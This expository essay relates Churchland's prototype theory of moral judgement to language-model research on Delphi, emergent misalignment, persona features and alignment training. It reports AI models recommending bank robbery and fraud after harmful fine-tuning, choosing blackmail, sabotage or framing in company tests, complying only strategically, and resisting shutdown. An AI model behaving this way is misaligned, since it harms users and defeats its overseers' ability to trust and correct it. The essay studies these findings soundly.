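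A network could also come to compute a rule. If training shrinks the protection axis until differences along it no longer affect classification, Nadia's two original prototypes differ only in deception, at 0.9 and 0.3. The network still has an activation space and prototypes, and it assigns each case to the nearer prototype. But its verdicts are the same as those of a learner that stores the rule "An act is wrong if its deception score is above 0.6."

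Dasgupta and her colleagues place rules and similarity at opposite ends of a scale, from using as few features as possible to using all of them. In their simplest task, a small network fell between a linear model, which behaved like a rule, and a model based on similarity to the training cases. Wider networks moved towards the similarity end, though network size made no difference with the celebrity pictures. On this scale, Churchland's theory makes a distinctive prediction only if moral verdicts depend on many features at once. If a trained network used just one or two, he could still say that it stored no sentence and consulted no list, but it would judge new cases as a rule-follower does.

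## How have language models trained on moral examples generalised?

Guarini's network started from random weights, so everything it could do with a moral case came from the verdicts he supplied. By contrast, developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, including novels, court reports and advice columns. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of chosen moral examples. When a fine-tuned model judges a new case well, the skill may come from those examples or from the earlier text.

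With two stages, the theory also predicts that if the first has already arranged wrongs by similarity, fine-tuning a model on one kind of wrong should change how it handles others.

### Delphi's verdicts on everyday life

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a language model with 11 billion weights fine-tuned on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. Most of the judges were educated white Americans working online. The team first presented Delphi in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), along with a public demonstration that received more than four million queries.

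Delphi matched the crowd's judgment on 92.8% of the situations left out of its training. OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-3 and GPT-4 scored 60.2% and 79.5% without examples, and GPT-3 reached 82.8% when its instructions included examples. Far more capable models have since replaced both. The comparison also favoured Delphi, because the test situations came from the same collection as its training examples and it had learned how these particular judges phrase their answers.

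Delphi still reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on only 0.1% of the examples (about 1,700), compared with 93.2% when trained on all of them. Using a thousand times as many moral examples only roughly halved the errors, from 13.1% to 6.8%. Much of Delphi's competence probably came from the text it was trained on before its training on these moral judgments.

Compound situations test whether Delphi relies on similar wording. "Killing a bear to save a child" and "killing a bear to please a child" differ by one word, but Delphi judged the first okay and the second wrong. The team wrote 259 situations that add context to a simple act. When the context changed people's judgment, Delphi's judgment always moved in the same direction, and it matched the size of the change in 74.5% of cases. A training set that mixed simple acts such as "speaking" with compound ones such as "speaking loudly in a library"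 produced 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for a set seven times larger that contained only simple acts.

These results rule out a learner that compares cases word by word. They fit both a learned similarity space in which saving a child lies far from pleasing one and a rule that permits killing an animal to save a person. Delphi's high agreement with people also doesn't show which moral theory describes it. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) points out that a utilitarian and a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results, would both call killing four people worse than killing one. Only cases on which the theories disagree can show which one fits.

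Churchland expects lopsided examples to produce lopsided categories, and some of Delphi's failures fit this prediction. Delphi's developers combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often those about poor or homeless people. When the statements were reworded to say that people *should* have the right, Delphi disagreed with only 0.2%. Some of the original disagreement may therefore have been about how the world is, since people without money often can't use the rights they have on paper.

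Delphi also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues call this a default judgment. Kang and colleagues found that networks drift towards a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs, and Delphi may have done the same here. It may equally have matched the case to the nearest category, because eating is normal and its American examples did little to train it to treat the left hand differently. Both explanations are also possible for an example in Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Delphi judged it okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but called $15 billion wasteful.

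Other failures involved excuses. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team's admission that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. Their later paper gives "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of the unusual queries on which Delphi makes mistakes that people rarely make. In everyday life, a good purpose often excuses a small wrong. A network that learned this from missed phone calls and skipped work had few examples of harms too large for a good purpose to excuse.

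To correct such mistakes, the team built a hybrid system. It breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases, and adds verdicts from ten moral principles, such as a rule against killing. A program then finds the verdict that best satisfies the logical relations among them. This system has stored rules in the strictest sense, because a program looks them up and applies them. The team added the rules because they thought examples alone would pass on the prejudices of the people who supplied them.

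### From bad car advice to bank robbery

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the values its developers intended it to have.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They asked each copy 44 other questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and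 counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct advice showed no such change.

This generalisation resembles the side effects that a similarity account predicts from retraining a network, but it extends to much less similar cases. Bad advice about brakes and advice to rob a bank have little in common except that both could harm someone.

A toy network shows how the spread could happen. Suppose one input is 1 if an answer would harm someone, another is 1 if the answer is about cars, and the output measures how readily the network gives the answer. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The trainer wants an output of 1 for a harmful answer about cars. The first error is 1, so both weights rise by 0.5 and the output for harmful car advice becomes 1. The output for harmful answers on every other subject also rises, from 0 to 0.5. If the trainer uses harmful answers on four subjects,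 each with its own input, the weight for harm approaches 0.8 and the weight for each subject approaches 0.2. A harmful answer on a fifth subject then gets an output of 0.8.

The spread occurs only because the network already has an input for harm in general. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found something comparable in a language model with 14 billion weights. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf identified a small set of directions in the model's activation space. Removing them throughout the fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing an equal number of random directions made no difference. Adding them to a model with no harmful fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

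Nadaf also found that, as in the toy network, the same amount of bad data did more damage when it covered four subjects, though the increase was larger than two simpler explanations together could account for. However, the evidence comes from a single model, and removing the directions also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour. The removal may therefore have stopped the model from learning the bad advice at all, leaving nothing to spread.

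### A region for bad acts or a bad character?

One explanation of emergent misalignment, suggested by Churchland's drawing, is that all bad acts lie in one region of the model's activation space, so training that makes one of them more likely makes its neighbours more likely too. Wang and colleagues favour another explanation, that the model adopts a character. Its earlier training included many stories about people who do wrong, and fine-tuning it to give harmful advice makes it answer as that sort of person would. Such a person also does other kinds of wrong, such as robbing banks.

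Wang and colleagues' evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activity pattern into features. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and only a few are active at once. They looked for features whose activity rose after harmful fine-tuning, then tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. From 2.1 million features, they selected the ten that most strongly controlled the misconduct. Strengthening one of them, named "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned copies. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

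Wang and colleagues rewarded a version of OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, and its written reasoning sometimes described the model as having a "bad boy" persona. The reward was a single number per answer, and o3-mini had no example answers to copy, so it can't have picked up the persona from the wording of its training examples.

A model's behaviour can also depend on the name of the AI it plays. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 with scenarios developed at the company. In one, an AI system had a chance to sabotage cancer research, and the model behaved much worse when that AI had a name other than Claude. Anthropic had trained the model to behave well as Claude, so a learned character explains the difference. A region for bad acts doesn't explain it, because the available acts were the same in both versions.

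Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features to their likely origins. In four models with public weights, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening individual features in well-behaved models raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. The web pages that activated the features most strongly included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on those pages did not reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning it on questions and answers derived from them did. The shared region does not easily explain this difference, since the pages and the answers have the same content. The character account fits it better, because a model can continue a story about a villain as its narrator, but speaks as the villain when it gives the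 villain's answers to a user. The difference may also come partly from the artificial wording of the question-and-answer pairs.

Some evidence favours a shared region for the virtues. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a model with 70 billion weights that gave no misaligned answers at first. After researchers fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, 40.7% of its answers were misaligned. They then steered its activity towards honesty, using a direction taken from the original model. This reduced misaligned answers to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. If steering towards one virtue also reduces other kinds of misconduct, the virtues may lie close together, as Churchland supposes. But the same effect would occur if steering made the model play an honest character.

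The two accounts make different predictions about a character with uneven vices, such as Leo, who robs strangers but never betrays a friend. Suppose we fine-tune a model on answers that recommend robbing strangers and always praise loyalty to the gang, then ask it about cheating a business partner who is also an old friend. If robbery and betrayal lie in the same region, the training on robbery should make the model more willing to recommend betrayal, although the praise of loyalty will have the opposite effect. If the model adopts a character, it should still oppose betraying friends. We could measure the effect of the loyalty training separately by fine-tuning another copy on praise of loyalty alone.

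At present the character account explains more of the results. It is closer to prototype theory than it sounds, because a villain is also a type that people and models learn from many examples. On this reading, a model matches its own situation to a typical kind of person, so the relevant likeness is between agents, whereas Churchland's drawing shows only likeness between acts.

*Persona-Model Collapse* suggests that harmful fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart. If so, the fine-tuned model should be worse at imitating both saints and villains, whereas a model that has only changed character should imitate either as well as before.

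Wang and colleagues found slightly more misconduct after training on subtle errors than after training on obviously wrong advice, which fits neither account easily. Obviously wrong advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, is surely more typical of bad advice than a subtle technical error, so it should lie nearer the centre of a region for bad acts and suggest a villain more clearly. Wang and colleagues note that the obviously wrong advice led to more absurd answers, which they did not count as misaligned, and this may explain the small difference.

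### Examples with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues came close to testing Clark's view that examples work best together with words in their attempt to stop Claude from misbehaving. They fine-tuned copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material, then tested them in scenarios that gave each copy a goal and a chance to reach it by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They recorded how often each copy took the unethical option.

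| Material used for further training | Unethical choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declines a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar transcripts in which the assistant also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same kind of transcripts, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| A far smaller set in which the assistant advises users on ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
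| The advice set without a final rewriting of the answers | 19% |

The assistant behaved equally well in the first two sets of transcripts, so good conduct alone doesn't explain why the second set worked better. To get the reasons in the second set, the researchers told the model to value things such as honesty and transparency while it wrote the transcripts, then deleted these instructions before the fine-tuning. The instructions may have improved the answers in other ways too. The last row of the table points in the same direction, since the final rewriting aligned the advice with Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values the company wants Claude to have.

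The advice set's effect is hard to explain if training spreads by surface likeness. The transcripts about declined temptations closely resembled the tests, while the advice conversations didn't, because the user faced the dilemma. Yet 3 million tokens of advice (a token is a word or part of one) improved behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of the transcripts. A prototype theorist can reply that advising against blackmail and declining to commit it lie close together in the model's learned space. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this, since they measured how the models behaved and not how far apart the cases were.

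In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They conclude that teaching principles can work better than using demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. This is very close to Clark's position. However, the evidence comes from a company testing its own products, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand why the methods work. Good behaviour in a test may also have several causes. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) warns against relying on behaviour alone, because a model's hidden reasoning sometimes shows that it is complying only strategically.

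Giving reasons with examples could help because an example alone can fit several different reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) makes this point about training data in which a person picks the better of two answers, since people may make the same choice for unrelated or even conflicting reasons. If Nadia prefers an answer that tells a patient his diagnosis, she may value honesty, or she may think that this patient will cope better if he knows. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares examples with and without reasons in three small models and reports that training on the reason made the behaviour generalise better. Only one of the three behaviours, concern for animal welfare, is plainly moral; the others were putting final answers in a box and resisting shutdown.

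Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated descriptions from examples more cleanly, using an invented world where a model chooses which ship to send on a trading run. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a Charter of seven rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the Charter and making the most money led to the same choice. In later tests where the two led to different choices, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. The descriptions had therefore determined which motive the model learned from the ambiguous examples.

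But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the Charter only 13% of the time. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so only the 164 showed which motive to act on. Similarly, the toy network that learned from contrasting falsehoods put most of its weight on the feature that differed. The language model still described and endorsed the Charter in conversation, though it mostly did not follow it.

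In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples showed five of the Charter's rules, and the models knew the other two only from the documents. They learned the five thoroughly. On the other two, one model scored 53%, compared with 19% for a version that had read unrelated documents, and another scored 37%, compared with 26%. Some of the documents included demonstrations of the two rules, and the gain shrank when the researchers replaced these with general descriptions. The results suggest that describing a rule without examples teaches conduct only weakly, as Churchland would expect. However, the rules concerned trade and were unlike anything the models had already learned. A language model that has read thousands of stories about liars might learn more from a sentence about lying.

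All these experiments teach the rule in advance and test the model without it. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) instead describes training a model to reason about whatever principles appear in its instructions, then giving it instructions that contain principles absent from its training. The model followed these new principles better than a model that only received them as instructions, and it committed fewer serious violations. Churchland would call the written principles scaffolding, but the result shows that practice with some rules can make a network better at following others. Clark's account needs this, because an agreement between colleagues helps only if they can apply a sentence they have never heard before.

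### Where a verdict forms inside a model

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce moral verdicts. They used 14 models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights and 227 pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens. In one pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs involve prudence, manners, taste or the use of evidence, such as whether someone verifies or trusts a surprising statistic, and some do not involve conduct. Five people who did not know the study's purpose checked how the pairs were classified. The researchers measured how strongly each model favoured words such as "good" or "wrong" as the continuation of a phrase.

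The researchers focused on attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. They ran a model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and recorded how much the verdict changed. Ten heads in each model had stood out on an earlier set of moral phrases. On the new pairs, these heads carried the same share of the total effect for moral verdicts as for verdicts about manners or prudence (ratio 1.00, 97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Disabling them removed a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better phrase, whichever norm was involved.

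These models could reach a verdict without the first division in Churchland's drawing, between actions that matter morally and those that don't. When Liga and colleagues added a single direction in activation space to a model's activity, the model judged all kinds of phrases more favourably, including descriptions of mere good or bad luck. This gives some support to the shared-region explanation of emergent misalignment. If careless car advice and robbery lie at the same end of one direction, training that favours the first could easily favour the second. But the study measured verdicts on phrases, and a model may call robbery wrong in one conversation and recommend it in another.

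The models nevertheless had information about which norm was at stake. When they completed a phrase such as "Mocking a crying child is a matter of", they gave the highest probability, in 81% to 92% of cases, to the standard that the annotators had chosen. The researchers then wrote 23 sets of "twins", which describe the same harm to different people. For example, a driver sets off without fastening her child's seatbelt in one twin and her own in the other. The first is a moral matter and the second mainly a matter of prudence.

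The researchers had already found neurons that responded differently to moral and non-moral pairs. Disabling these neurons weakened the verdicts on both twins by about the same amount, so they responded more to the situation than to the moral standard. But a simple classifier trained on the other pairs identified the moral twin from the models' activity 90% of the time.

How alike two cases are therefore depends on which part of the network's activity we measure. The seatbelt cases are close in subject matter but further apart in moral standing. Goodman raised this problem about similarity in general. The classifier also doesn't establish that the network uses prototypes, because a network can separate two categories without comparing new cases with a prototype.

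Liga and colleagues found that features earlier tests had identified as moral mostly responded to the word "morally" at the end of a prompt. The features were 70% to 99% as active for non-moral phrases, such as one about a harvest after steady rain, as for moral phrases. This is a concern for much of this research, because distances between moral cases measured with such features would mostly reflect whether the prompts ended in the same word. Liga and colleagues also cite a 2026 report by Reblitz-Richardson that a model's representations of different moral concepts share a component. This would fit a broad region for moral matters, but a shared component doesn't show whether lying is closer to cheating than to murder.

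### Does distance predict the next verdict?

The closest thing to a test of this is work on emergent misalignment. The effects of harmful fine-tuning spread unevenly, so a model may answer one question badly and another well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activity on the test questions before harmful fine-tuning and found that they could use it to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. They also found that the fine-tuning changed the model's activity in similar ways on the training and test questions.

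Churchland's theory predicts, more specifically, that answers should change most on the questions nearest to the training examples. Activity before fine-tuning could predict later answers for other reasons. For example, a question about ruling the world may lead to villainous answers whatever the model has learned, unlike a question about a hangover. The researchers describe some of their evidence as only a potential signal.

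Liga and colleagues review earlier searches for moral neurons, features and directions, but describe no measurement of the distance between moral cases. None of the experiments on Delphi, Claude or the misaligned models measured this distance either. So it seems nobody has yet shown whether distance in a language model's learned space predicts its verdict on a new moral case.

Wang and colleagues' eight fields of bad advice would be a good starting point for a test. Before any fine-tuning, a researcher could measure how similar each field is to fifty other kinds of misconduct, such as forging a signature or spreading a rumour, and predict which would increase most after training on bad advice about cars, health or law. If similarity between acts drives the spread, the ranking of these increases should depend on the field. Bad financial advice should increase fraud more than violence, and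 bad health advice should increase neglect more than forgery. If the model instead adopts a generally villainous character, the ranking should be much the same for every field.

These experiments leave open whether a language model's confidence falls as cases become less familiar. Delphi's compound cases added context to familiar acts, but nobody varied how strange the cases were while keeping the relevant rule fixed. The experiments also don't settle whether the models rely on prototypes or exemplars, because none trained a model on two separate clusters of wrongs and then tested it on cases in between.
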